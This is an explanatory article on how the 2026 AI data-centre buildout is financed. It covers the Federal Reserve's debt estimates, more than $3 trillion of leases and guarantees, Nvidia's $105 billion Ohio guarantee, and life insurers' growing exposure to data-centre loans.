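According to the Fed, companies had issued more than $680 billion of advanced computing debt in 2026 by October, about five times the $130 billion they issued in all of 2023. Borrowers have to make payments on fixed dates however much AI earns, whereas a fall in a company's share price makes its shareholders poorer but doesn't increase what the company owes.

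In November 2026 the Board gave the subject its own section, "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout". Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that none of the five previous editions had one. In November 2025 the Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, had already warned that high leverage could lead to deep losses if AI disappointed, according to the trade magazine Treasury Today. He and another governor, Lisa Cook, promised to scrutinise the complicated mix of funding behind AI companies.

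### What the Fed counts

The Fed defines advanced computing debt by what the money pays for, so bonds from Alphabet and from a small developer can both count. The issuance figure covers public deals and Rule 144A securities, which companies sell only to large institutions, without registering them with the regulator. It leaves out Section 4(a)(2) placements, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). In these placements, a borrower negotiates directly with a small group of lenders, often insurers.

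That boundary is legal rather than economic. The Fed could count one developer's debt and miss another's because they used different exemptions, even if both had built identical data centres, signed identical leases and borrowed the same sum from the same investors.

It is also hard to tell what a big company's bond pays for. Amazon pays for warehouses and data centres out of the same cash, and large companies often borrow for "general corporate purposes". Fed staff had to decide how much of each bond to count as AI debt, and press accounts don't explain how they did it.

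Other estimates for 2026 are lower. 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026), a Chinese news item, puts worldwide AI-related issuance at $599 billion by 29 November. 中财网's *AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元* (2026) gives a Goldman Sachs count of $489 billion from July.

| Estimate of new debt in 2026 | Up to | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, advanced computing debt | October | More than $680 billion |
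| Worldwide AI-related debt (金融界) | 29 November | $599 billion |
| Goldman Sachs, AI-related debt (中财网) | Late July | $489 billion |
| Investment-grade AI-related bonds (EconoTimes) | Not stated | About $368 billion |
| Bonds of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (EconoTimes) | Not stated | $228–296 billion |

The gap between the first two rows is odd because the Fed's figure is higher, even though the $599 billion estimate covers the whole world, runs a month longer and includes some private debt. Without November's $80 billion, that estimate is about $519 billion, so the Fed's figure was roughly 30% higher at the same point in the year. Fed staff probably count more borrowers, or a larger part of each borrower's debt.

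Nobody disputes that issuance is rising, though. The 金融界 figure for 2025 was $226 billion, so issuance on that measure had more than doubled with a month of 2026 left. *AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing* (Tiarsmith, 2026) cites JPMorgan for that comparison. The US government sells its long-term bonds to many of the same pension funds and insurers that buy the AI companies' debt. The percentage somewhat overstates the AI companies' importance, because the government also borrows heavily at short maturities.

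### New borrowing and debt outstanding

The $680 billion is the debt that companies issued over ten months. The Fed also estimates that in October borrowers still owed more than $1.1 trillion in public debt tied to advanced computing. Adding the two figures would count much of the same debt twice. Issuance can also rise without increasing the amount owed, as when a company sells $10 billion of bonds to repay $10 billion of old ones.

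If all of the 2026 issuance were public and still outstanding, it would make up about 60% of the stock of advanced computing debt, so most of that debt would be less than a year old. Few borrowers have had to refinance yet, so a low default rate is weak evidence that the loans are sound.

The Fed's best-known percentage also measures new borrowing rather than total debt. Advanced computing accounted for about 31% of the investment-grade debt that non-financial companies issued in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. The 31% must count only the investment-grade part of the $680 billion. If it counted all of it, the market would be $2.2 trillion in ten months, far more than such companies normally sell. EconoTimes estimates the investment-grade part at $368 billion, which implies a believable market of about $1.2 trillion.

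The share of existing bonds is much smaller. Investment-grade corporate bonds totalled $8.3 trillion at the end of 2025, so the $1.1 trillion would equal only about 13% of that market even if all of it were rated investment grade. An investor who bought a slice of every new bond in 2026 holds far more AI risk than one who bought the whole market a few years ago, but the second investor's share of AI debt will rise each year that AI companies keep borrowing at this pace.

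Private credit makes the total uncertain. Lenders seldom publish terms, and they usually keep loans instead of trading them, so there is no market price and often no public record. If a developer has agreed a $5 billion loan but drawn only $1 billion, either figure could go into an estimate. A fund may also borrow from a bank to lend to a developer, which creates two debts for one data centre.

Goldman Sachs put private-market data-centre deals at nearly $200 billion since the start of 2025, according to 中财网. If none of these deals overlap with the debt the Fed counted and the borrowers have drawn all the money, they would add less than a fifth to the Fed's figure, bringing the total to about $1.3 trillion. They matter more than their size suggests for working out which lenders would lose money.

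### The companies that owe it

樊 reports from the November edition that investment-grade technology companies issued most of the new debt. In Goldman's July count, the large cloud companies directly issued about 40% of the total, or nearly $200 billion. The rest came from other technology firms, data-centre developers, companies that rent out AI chips, and project companies that exist only to own a site.

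Barr gave a separate figure in Milan for the seven largest AI firms, which in the Board's data are Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Lichtenberg quotes him as saying that the debt on their balance sheets "is expected to exceed $800 billion before year's end". EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) puts the total above $800 billion as early as the second quarter. The two figures can't both be right unless the firms later repaid some of the debt, and Barr's own words are the better evidence.

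The $800 billion covers all the reported debt of the seven firms, including the money Broadcom borrowed to buy the software company VMware in 2023, but not the debt of developers and project companies. It is therefore not a part of the $1.1 trillion. It also excludes more than $3 trillion of leases, guarantees and other commitments that accounting rules keep out of reported debt.

"Investment grade" covers companies in very different financial positions. Amazon had sold about $53 billion of bonds by July and has a huge retail and cloud business to repay them from. Oracle had sold about $25 billion. According to 中财网, Oracle's long-term debt rose from $96 billion to $149 billion in a year, it had $31.3 billion of cash, and the rating agency S&P cut its rating to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. One more cut would force some funds to sell Oracle's bonds, because their rules limit how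 much lower-rated debt they can hold. The high-yield market, which would have to absorb those bonds, is only about a fifth the size of the investment-grade market.

### Four ways to borrow, and who loses first

Investors in a hyperscaler's own bonds, such as Amazon's $53 billion, have a claim on the whole company, not on any particular data centre. If the company's AI investments disappoint, profits fall and shareholders lose first. Bondholders miss a payment only if the whole company cannot pay. Their bonds can still lose market value, since the price of a bond that matures in ten years drops by around 8% if investors demand an extra percentage point of yield.

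**Private lending to a project company.** In October 2025, Meta announced a joint venture with funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl to build its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana for about $27 billion. The funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Meta rents the site. The bond manager Pimco and other investors bought the venture's debt in a private sale. The debt took the form of notes, but as with an ordinary loan to a project company, the venture owes the money and its lenders have no general claim on Meta.

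In a deal like this, the venture's owners take losses before the lenders do. Suppose a site costs $10 billion, with $2 billion from the owners and $8 billion from lenders. If the tenant leaves and the site sells for $7 billion, the owners lose their full $2 billion and the lenders lose $1 billion, or 12.5% of what they lent. In the Hyperion deal, Meta guaranteed part of the site's value, so it could have to cover some of the lenders' loss.

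**Securities backed by rents.** Also in October 2025, the investment firm Blackstone sought to raise about $3.5 billion by selling commercial mortgage bonds backed by ten data centres that belong to its company QTS. The tenants' rents go towards the mortgage. The mortgage payments go first to holders of the senior bonds, who accept a lower yield, and what remains goes to holders of the junior bonds.

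Suppose the buildings are worth $5 billion and the bonds consist of a $2.5 billion senior slice and a $1 billion junior one. If the buildings turn out to be worth only $3 billion, the owner loses its $1.5 billion stake, the junior investors lose half their money and the senior investors lose nothing. This works well for the senior investors as long as the tenants keep paying. But while an apartment block has hundreds of tenants, a data centre may have a single large one, and all the rent stops if that tenant leaves.

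Some data-centre debt is secured on AI chips. In July 2025, CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, announced a $2.6 billion loan to buy equipment for a contract with OpenAI. The interest rate was 4 percentage points above a benchmark for overnight loans, much more than Amazon would pay. CoreWeave's shareholders take losses before its lenders do. If the company defaults, the lenders can take the chips and sell them or rent them out.

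A borrower would probably default when demand for computing is weak, which is also when used chips are worth least. materialtech's newsletter *data centers the canary in the ai hype coalmine* names Crusoe, Fluidstack and Lambda alongside CoreWeave as companies that pledge chips to finance data centres, and reports experts' concern about a "self-reinforcing leverage loop". For example, a company could start with $1 billion of chips, borrow 70% of their value, and buy $700 million of new chips. It could then pledge those to borrow $490 million for more chips, and keep repeating the process until it had $3.3 billion of chips and $2.3 billion of debt. A 30% fall in the price of chips would then wipe out the $1 billion it started with.

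Few lenders would let a borrower complete that loop, and they usually want a signed customer contract as well as the chips. But chips lose value just by ageing, so the company has to repay the loan faster than its collateral loses value.

### The lenders

High-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private-debt vehicles hold the riskier slices of data-centre debt, according to the Board's section. In a downturn, losses could also reach mutual funds, pension funds and banks. *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, adds real estate investment trusts and small investors to the list.

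The Fed estimates that the biggest US banking groups have nearly $1 trillion at stake in the data-centre build-out, EconoTimes reports. This includes exposure to technology giants, data-centre developers, project entities, private credit vehicles and utilities. The risk is lower than the total may suggest, because it includes loans to some of the world's most profitable companies as well as loans to developers with a single tenant. In the Fed's 2025 stress test, 22 large banks stayed above their minimum capital despite hypothetical losses of roughly $550 billion. A 5% loss on the data-centre total would be about $50 billion, less than a tenth of that amount.

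However, a bank can be exposed to the same data centre through several loans. It may lend to the developer, to the private fund that also lends to the developer, and to the utility that built a power line for the site. Each loan could look safe to the person who approved it. Barr was concerned that investors would not know where the risk lay, which he said "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts". International Banker's *Financing the AI Boom* (2026) found that creditors were already asking for clarity in October.

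### Why the Board still rated borrowing "moderate"

The borrowing rating covers all US businesses and households, which together owe more than $40 trillion. Public advanced computing debt is less than 3% of that.

The Board looks mainly at debt relative to the size of the economy, and by that measure the total has been shrinking. The Board reports that business debt continued its gradual decline as a share of output in November, and household debt continued its long decline. Most homeowners had substantial equity in their homes. Late payments on car loans were well above their historical median, but car loans are a small part of what households owe.

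One category of debt can grow quickly even as total debt shrinks relative to the economy. If the economy grows by 5% in a year before adjusting for inflation, debts of $40 trillion can grow by $2 trillion without changing the ratio of debt to GDP. AI companies' $680 billion would be about a third of that increase, even if none of it replaced older debt. For the ratio to fall, other borrowers would only have to be a little more cautious than usual.

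John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, argued in August that companies with high earnings were managing the increase in borrowing. He told Reuters he was "not as worried about the financial stability from the leverage right now", in an interview that appears in The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026). Barr took a similar view in November, after the Fed had published its count. He was less concerned about direct losses because the debt behind the boom was still limited, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

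These are good reasons for the rating, but a category of debt can be dangerous even if it is a small share of the total. US subprime mortgages, the home loans to riskier borrowers that set off the financial crisis of 2007–09, came to around $1.3 trillion in 2007, less than a tenth of household debt. They did so much damage because the banks and funds that held them had little capital and had financed them with short-term loans that lenders could refuse to renew. Pension funds and insurers, which are less vulnerable to runs, hold much of today's AI debt. That difference matters, but a ratio of debt to output doesn't measure who the lenders are.

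The Board seems to have recognised this. According to now財經, it did not change the overall rating but described the links among data-centre companies, public credit markets, private lenders and special-purpose vehicles as a vulnerability that needs close monitoring.

### Is this the telecom boom again?

Both the Board and Barr compared the data-centre boom with the broadband boom of the late 1990s, when telecom companies laid fibre-optic cable across the United States and under the oceans. Barr found that the hyperscalers' cumulative capital spending and debt issuance since 2020 had not yet passed the telecom companies' totals from 1995 onward. The Board thought the present cycle might soon overtake the telecom one.

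The Fed's comparison almost certainly adjusts for the size of the economy, which in current dollars was about a third as large in 2000 as it is now. Without that adjustment, Barr's finding would be surprising. Telecom companies invested more than $500 billion in the five years after Congress opened the industry to competition in 1996, while Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent about $400 billion in 2025 alone. Relative to the economy, the two booms may well be close in size.

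Housing investment peaked at 6.6% of US output before the financial crisis, and in August the data-centre build-out was still less than half that, according to a note by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, quoted in The Star.

The telecom industry had borrowed much more heavily relative to the economy. In July 2002 Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told the Senate that the industry was struggling under nearly $1 trillion of debt. That was about 9% of US output then, while the Fed's $1.1 trillion is about 3.5% of output today. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because Powell's covered the whole industry, including old telephone companies with steady customers, and the Fed's omits much private credit. Adding $200 billion for private deals would raise today's share to only about 4%.

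Prices for network capacity collapsed because too many telecom companies had built along the same routes and better equipment let each strand of fibre carry far more traffic. Most of the cable lay unused. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom, which had admitted to accounting fraud, filed that July with about $41 billion, in what was then the largest US bankruptcy. Its bondholders recovered about 36 cents on the dollar.

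The telecom bust is a precedent for large losses on infrastructure built too early, but a poor one for a banking crisis. No large US bank failed because of it, and the 2001 recession was mild. Shareholders and bondholders bore most of the losses, and few of them had to sell other assets to repay their own lenders.

The hyperscalers' cash flow is the biggest difference between this boom and the telecom boom. Many of the new telecom companies had never made a profit and had to borrow to pay interest on earlier loans. The hyperscalers started with large earnings from advertising, software and cloud services, so they could pay for most of their early data centres without borrowing. The Board noted that this advantage lasted until 2026. Spending has since grown faster than earnings, and lenders or shareholders have to fund every further increase. Data-centre developers and companies that rent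 out chips have always had finances more like those of the telecom start-ups.

Chips also wear out much sooner than fibre-optic cable, which lasts for decades. Investors who bought fibre cheaply out of bankruptcy made good use of it when internet traffic caught up. The hyperscalers write off their servers over five or six years, and a chip may stop being competitive before then. Chips bought for $60 billion cost $10 billion a year over a six-year life, or $20 billion a year over three years. A company that buys chips with ten-year bonds will still owe the money after the chips are no longer useful. The buildings and power connections last far longer, so lenders who finance only those have better collateral, provided that someone still wants a data centre there.

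The short life of AI chips is bad for lenders, but it would help the industry recover. Unused fibre depressed prices for years because it stayed usable. If AI companies stopped buying chips tomorrow, much of the excess computing capacity would be obsolete by about 2030, and prices could recover as it went out of use. Lenders whose loans fell due before prices recovered would benefit little.

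## Leases, guarantees and investments that tie AI companies together

The Fed estimated in November that seven large technology firms had, by mid-2026, more than $3 trillion of commitments that their balance sheets did not show as debt. Most are future rent and purchase orders. A small share are promises to pay if another company can't, which help weaker companies borrow.

A balance sheet mainly lists what a company owes now. A company that borrows $10 billion has received the cash and must repay it, so it reports a debt. A company that agrees to rent a data centre from 2028 has received nothing yet, and one that guarantees someone else's loan may never have to pay. Under US accounting rules, companies disclose most such commitments in the notes to their accounts but do not include them in the headline debt figure.

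### Four contracts and how they appear in the accounts

Suppose a hyperscaler signs a 15-year lease, at $1 billion a year, on a data centre that will open in 2028. Until the centre opens, the company reports no liability for the lease and discloses the $15 billion in a note to its accounts. Once it can use the building, it records the present value of the rent, which is the sum that would cover all 15 payments if it earned interest in the meantime. At 5% interest, that is about $10.4 billion. Companies often list this amount as a lease liability, separately from their bonds and loans. To borrow the money for construction, the developer shows lenders the signed lease as proof of future income.

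When a company guarantees another firm's loan, it pays the lender if the borrower doesn't. It first records a liability roughly equal to what an outsider would charge for the same guarantee. If that is $100 million for a $5 billion loan, the guarantor reports about $100 million and discloses the $5 billion maximum in a note to its financial statements. It increases the liability if it later expects a larger loss. The borrower reports the whole loan as debt.

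Makers of GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, often give residual value guarantees to help AI companies buy the chips, according to 樊's account of the Fed's report. The guarantees reassure lenders who accept the chips as collateral. If the maker guarantees that a batch will be worth $4 billion after three years and it sells for $2.5 billion, the maker pays the $1.5 billion difference. The maker can normally count the original sale as revenue on delivery, minus the estimated cost of the guarantee. That estimate is small if the maker expects its chips to hold their value, so its reported revenue depends partly on its forecast of resale prices.

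A tenant can also give a residual value guarantee. Meta's first lease on its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana runs for only four years, with options to renew, but its guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation. Lease accounting rules require a tenant to record a payment under such a guarantee only if the payment is probable. Meta judged payment "not probable" and recorded no liability, according to a company filing quoted in *How to Read an AI Headline*, a newsletter article by Cape Fear Advisors (2026). Meta could owe up to $28 billion under its guarantees.

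A company that owns an equity stake in a customer records it as an asset and can lose no more than its value. The company updates the value of listed shares every quarter, but often keeps private shares at their purchase price until a new funding round or a clear loss gives it a reason to change the figure. The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI* puts Nvidia's stake in SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, at roughly $21 billion at the end of June 2026. The accounts show the value of such a stake, but not that the investor may lose the customer's orders at the same time as the shares fall.

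### Following the money through one deal

The following example uses invented numbers. A chip maker pays $2 billion for new shares in a small cloud company. The cloud company borrows $8 billion from private lenders and spends all $10 billion on the maker's chips. A hyperscaler leases half the chips for five years at $1.6 billion a year, and the cloud company pledges that rent and all the chips to its lenders. The cloud company expects AI start-ups to rent the other half for the same price. Running the chips costs $0.6 billion a year, and repaying the loan at 8% interest takes five yearly payments of $2 billion.

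The chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue, although $2 billion of that was its own cash coming back. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, it ends up with $5 billion more cash than it started with, plus the shares. The cloud company reports $8 billion of debt. The hyperscaler reports no debt and, until the lease begins, no liability, even though the lenders made the loan because it had promised to pay $8 billion in rent.

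| Billions of dollars a year | Demand holds | Demand falls by half |
|---|---|---|
| Rent from the hyperscaler | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Rent from start-ups | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Running costs | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Cash available for the loan | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Loan payment due | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Left for shareholders, or missing | 0.6 | −0.2 |

If demand holds, the lenders get their money back with interest and the shareholders collect $3 billion over five years. The hyperscaler gets the computing power it needs without buying any chips.

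If demand falls by half, the start-ups rent half as much. The hyperscaler also needs only half of the chips it leases, but it must still pay for all of them, so it spends $0.8 billion a year on chips it doesn't need. The cloud company's shareholders lose the $0.6 billion a year they expected, and its lenders receive $0.2 billion a year less than they are due. The hyperscaler therefore bears half of the total loss of $1.6 billion a year. Without the lease, the hyperscaler would have cut its rent to $0.8 billion a year, and the lenders would have received only $1 billion of the $2 billion due to them each year.

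The chip maker's shares in the cloud company are now worth little or nothing. The chip maker still made money on this deal, but new orders could fall by much more than half, even to zero for a while, because existing chips can meet the lower demand. If the chip maker had also given the lenders a residual value guarantee, it might have to pay them just as its own income fell sharply.

This deal is circular financing. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such arrangements make underlying demand "hard to gauge". In the example, a reader of the chip maker's accounts sees $10 billion of sales but cannot tell how much of that would have happened without the chip maker's help.

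Suppliers have long financed their customers, and the practice is not wrong in itself. Car and aircraft makers do it routinely. In the example, outside lenders put up 80% of the money after looking at a real lease, so most of the sale was not strictly circular. The practice becomes dangerous when the buyer has few paying customers of its own. In the late 1990s, the equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent new telecom companies money to buy their products, and took heavy losses when many of those companies failed.

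### What the $3 trillion contains

Lichtenberg reports that Fed staff counted more than $1 trillion of leases that had not begun at seven firms, plus more than $2 trillion of residual value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts. A take-or-pay contract requires the buyer to pay for an agreed quantity of, for example, chips or electricity, even if the buyer doesn't use all of it. The figures run through the second quarter of 2026 and exclude the roughly $800 billion of debt that the firms do report.

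Barr described the $3 trillion as the "potential maximum nominal value" of the obligations. "Nominal" means that the total includes payments due in the 2040s at full value, and "maximum" means that it assumes guarantors will have to pay every guarantee in full. The total is not a forecast of losses or a measure of debt already issued, and the Fed cautions that it is "not directly comparable" with debt on the balance sheet. The firms will also get something in return for most of the money. If the leased data centres were worth a fifth less than the rent, the loss on $1.1 trillion of leases would be about $220 billion, spread over many years.

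Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the total from the seven firms' own filings:

| Commitment | Total | Largest single amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet begun | $1.14 trillion | Microsoft, $329 billion |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | Alphabet, $707 billion |
| Guarantees for other companies, at their maximum | $115 billion | Alphabet, $51 billion |

These add up to $3.18 trillion, about 4% more than the newsletter's reading of the Fed's chart. That is close enough to make the breakdown believable, although the Fed has not explained exactly which contracts it counted. Some of them may have little to do with AI. Alphabet's $707 billion, for example, includes contracts for content, presumably programmes for YouTube.

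Guarantees for other companies make up only about 4% of the rebuilt total. The rest is the seven firms' own rent and orders, which they have to pay for even if no other company fails. The $3 trillion is therefore more likely to cost the firms money than if it consisted mainly of guarantees.

Some spending is probably counted more than once. For example, a hyperscaler may have ordered chips from Nvidia, while Nvidia, which has $279 billion of supply and capacity commitments, has ordered parts for those chips from its suppliers. Adding the $3 trillion to the $1.1 trillion of outstanding advanced computing debt would also count some obligations twice, because developers borrow against hyperscalers' leases and use the rent to repay the loans. In the worked example, adding the $8 billion lease to the $8 billion loan would give $16 billion of obligations for chips that cost $10 billion.

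The firms will record the leases on their balance sheets as the buildings open. If the $1.14 trillion of rent were spread evenly over 15 years and discounted at 5%, the lease liabilities would total about $790 billion, nearly as much as all the firms' reported debt, even without new borrowing. Barr noted that these commitments had been growing faster than the firms' recorded debt, according to EconoTimes.

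### Can the large firms afford to absorb the losses?

In a passage that Cape Fear Advisors quotes, the Fed says these ties mean that large technology firms "may absorb losses in the event of a future downturn", which would protect lenders to weaker companies. But the Fed also says the large firms' exposure "may be substantially larger than suggested by their on-balance-sheet liabilities".

A hyperscaler's promise to pay can protect lenders while also making them depend on its ability to pay. In the worked example, the lenders lost little because the hyperscaler took a large loss. If the hyperscaler can easily afford the $0.8 billion a year, paying it makes the system safer. But if it has made so many similar promises that it can't meet them all, the lenders' protection may fail when they need it.

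The hyperscalers are already spending their enormous incomes. Capital spending at the five largest more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, according to the economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) in *Financing the AI Buildout*. He expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, to exceed the cash that their businesses bring in.

Hyperscalers could free up a lot of cash by building less. One that planned to spend $200 billion on new data centres could cut that to $100 billion and use the savings to pay rent on sites it no longer needed. This is a strong reason to expect the firms to honour their leases. Take-or-pay contracts weaken that reason, because a firm cannot simply cancel orders it has promised to pay for. Any orders it does cancel reduce its suppliers' income, and two of the biggest suppliers, Nvidia and Broadcom, are among the seven firms that are supposed to absorb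 losses.

Van Nieuwerburgh argues that leases and separately owned projects shift risk rather than remove it, and that they can increase borrowing against the data centres. In a March 2026 draft, he put debt at 70–80% of the value of many buildings and their power equipment. At 75%, the value can fall by a quarter before the lenders lose anything. The hyperscaler renting the building may have very little debt, so its accounts are a poor guide to how much borrowing its rent supports.

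### Nvidia's guarantee for a data centre in Ohio

On 17 August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of the value of a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, which is owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build and own the campus, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, will rent it for 20 years. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, months after OpenAI and SoftBank invested $1 billion (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026, *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, Reuters). In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's computing systems. According to NVIDIA (2026), the first phase will have 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity, and the campus will open in stages from 2028.

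The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* describes the guarantee agreement that Nvidia attached to its quarterly report. The guarantee covers the buildings and their power supply, so it lasts longer than a guarantee on chips. The guaranteed minimum value consists of data centre, power and transmission costs, and the $105 billion limit applies to this guarantee and all related ones combined.

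Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, explains the terms in a separate filing. Nvidia pays only if OpenAI becomes insolvent or defaults on a lease. SB Energy must then try to find another tenant at the same price and, if that fails, try to sell the site. Nvidia covers any remaining shortfall, and OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia. For instance, if the guaranteed value were $80 billion and SB Energy recovered $50 billion, Nvidia would owe $30 billion.

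SB Energy's lenders are much safer with this guarantee. OpenAI has no public credit rating, and Van Nieuwerburgh doubts that companies like it could support infrastructure borrowing on this scale by themselves. Nvidia earns far more. Estrada (2026) reports revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to late July and adjusted earnings of $2.22 a share, which comes to about $53 billion on roughly 24 billion shares. At that rate, the largest possible payment would take two quarters' profit, which would hurt shareholders badly but would not threaten the company.

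Nvidia estimates that each generation of systems at the site could bring it $150–200 billion in revenue, according to a news item on Webull, a trading platform. If OpenAI paid for one full generation before it got into trouble, Nvidia's sales would exceed the most it could owe on the guarantee, though it would have spent a good part of that money making the systems.

But Nvidia's profits would probably be much lower in a year when it had to pay. The State of AI, a newsletter, points out that the outcome depends on whether SB Energy could find a new tenant after OpenAI became insolvent. A rival might want the site if OpenAI failed because of its own mistakes, but few companies would want another 4.25 gigawatts if it failed because customers would not pay enough for AI. In that second case, Nvidia would be losing orders from OpenAI and others when it had to pay SB Energy, and OpenAI's promise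 to repay Nvidia would be worth very little. The requirement to use Nvidia's systems, if it still applied to a new tenant, could also deter companies that design their own chips, such as Google.

Nvidia's balance sheet shows little of this risk. The guarantee takes effect in stages as OpenAI's leases begin, so Nvidia could owe almost nothing before 2028, and the guarantee then shrinks over the following 20 years. The commitment is easy to miss, though Nvidia's filings disclose its limit and main terms. It is also a sudden change for Nvidia, whose disclosed guarantees for partners' leases totaled $3.5 billion before the Ohio deal, according to *Nvidia weighs $250 billion guarantee* (James, 2026).

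Nvidia signed the guarantee after the second quarter ended, so the Fed may not have included it in its $3 trillion total. Adding it to Cape Fear Advisors' total would bring guarantees for other companies to $220 billion, or about 7% of all the commitments. The large firms could probably pay that over several years. Their leases and purchase contracts would be harder to pay, because they total about 14 times as much and fall due whether or not anyone defaults.

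In the Ohio negotiations, Nvidia considered guaranteeing about $250 billion but had cut this to less than $120 billion by 14 August (Fortune, 2026). The final guarantee covers the value of the site instead of OpenAI's rent. These changes reduce the risk to Nvidia's shareholders but leave more of it with SB Energy and its lenders, who would bear any loss above the $105 billion limit.

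## Why life insurers hold AI debt and what they could lose

Barclays estimated in October 2026 that US life insurers own about 15% of public data-centre credit and up to 85% of some individual deals. It also calculated that one large insurer, Athene, has digital-infrastructure holdings equal to 105% of its statutory surplus, its cushion against losses. A 10% loss on those holdings would therefore cost Athene about a tenth of its surplus, which a profitable insurer could probably survive. Larger losses would be much more dangerous, as would losses that came while rating agencies were downgrading the debt and customers were withdrawing their money.

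### From an annuity to a data-centre loan

An annuity is a contract in which a saver pays an insurer a sum now in exchange for a guaranteed income or rate of return. One popular kind, the multiyear guaranteed annuity, pays a fixed rate for a set number of years, much like a bank savings certificate. *US annuity boom fuels private credit surge that worries regulators* (Rosanes, 2026) links the growth in annuity sales to insurers' growing demand for private credit.

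Suppose a saver pays $100,000 for an annuity that guarantees 5.5% a year for seven years. Before costs, the insurer keeps $1,000 a year if it invests the money in public bonds that yield 6.5%, or $2,500 if it lends the money to a data-centre project at 8%. If the insurer holds $8,000 of its own capital against the contract, the extra $1,500 raises its yearly return on that capital by almost 19 percentage points.

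The gap in this example is not extreme. S&P Global (2026) reports that private credit can yield over 2 percentage points more than public bonds with similar ratings. Part of the extra yield compensates the lender for holding a loan that is hard to sell. An insurer that won't need the money for years can hold such a loan more easily than a bank or mutual fund. But another part may compensate for default risk that the rating understates, and an insurer is no better protected against that risk than other lenders.

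The insurer often buys the loan from a company in the same group. The investment firm Apollo owns Athene, and its rival KKR owns another big annuity seller, Global Atlantic. Such a firm finds a developer that needs money, negotiates the terms and places some of the debt with its insurer. The insurer pays the firm a fee for managing the assets. Apollo put about $38 billion into infrastructure, digital platforms and computing capacity from 2022 to 2025, according to Milliman, an actuarial consultancy. Milliman suggests that developers may now seek such loans from large asset managers with insurance partners instead of small regional banks.

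Retirement Income Journal's *How Leveraged Are Bermuda Triangle Life Insurers?* points out that affiliated insurers and managers can sometimes control both sides of a large transaction. A manager that earns fees on every loan has a reason to keep lending. Apollo owns Athene, so it would also lose money if the loans went bad. That should make it careful, but it collects fees every year and the losses might not show for a decade.

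These ties extend beyond the two best-known groups. A 2025 study by Federal Reserve staff covered 176 business development companies, 28 of which were affiliated with a life insurer at some point.

Apollo's chief executive, Marc Rowan, told a conference in Austin on 17 November 2026 that AI infrastructure might need up to $8 trillion of financing and that insurers would be a more powerful source of it than banks, according to 东方财富网's *阿波罗全球管理CEO称保险资金将支撑规模高达8万亿美元的AI建设热潮* (2026), a Chinese news item. Rowan has an obvious interest in saying so, and insurers could supply only part of that sum. US life insurers had $11.2 trillion of assets at the end of 2025, about $850 billion more than a year earlier. If they put a tenth of that increase into AI projects every year, reaching $8 trillion would take almost a century.

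### How ratings set the capital requirement

State officials, not the Fed, regulate US insurers. They work through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which sets the common formula for the capital an insurer must hold. The capital charge for a bond or loan depends mainly on its credit rating. The table shows the NAIC's 2021 base charges for ordinary bonds, before adjustments for diversification and tax.

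| Rating | Charge | Capital needed for a $1 billion holding |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.16% | $1.6 million |
| A | 0.82% | $8 million |
| BBB | 1.52% | $15 million |
| BBB− (lowest investment grade) | 2.17% | $22 million |
| BB | 4.54% | $45 million |
| BB− | 6.02% | $60 million |
| B | 9.54% | $95 million |

An insurer would therefore do best with a loan that pays like a BB loan but has a BBB rating, since it would earn the higher yield while holding a third of the capital a BB loan requires. Such loans can pile up at insurers without anyone cheating. If rating agencies err in both directions, the loans they rate too generously will look the most attractive to insurers.

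In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that the NAIC was reviewing insurers' data-centre holdings. According to *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* (Lucas, 2026), the review covers the creditworthiness of the tenants, the clauses that let them leave, and the builders' records of delays and cost overruns. Many of the projects had investment-grade ratings while still under construction. Most of the ratings are also private. The rating agency gives them to the investors and the NAIC but does not publish them, so outside analysts cannot check the reasoning.

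The three subjects match the ways a sound-looking loan could fail. A start-up may fail before its 15-year lease ends. A rich tenant may be free to leave long before 15 years are up, as Meta is after four years at its Louisiana site. If a building opens a year late, the developer has to pay interest without receiving rent, and the tenant may have the right to cancel.

The NAIC told the Financial Times that its valuation office looks at data centres as part of its ongoing work across many asset types. The review is therefore evidence that regulators doubt the ratings, but not that the ratings are wrong.

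Since January 2026 the NAIC has been able to override a rating that differs from its own analysis by more than three notches (a notch is one step on the scale, such as BBB to BBB−). If an agency rated a $1 billion loan BBB and the NAIC overrode that with BB−, four notches lower, the capital an insurer must hold against it would rise from $15 million to $60 million.

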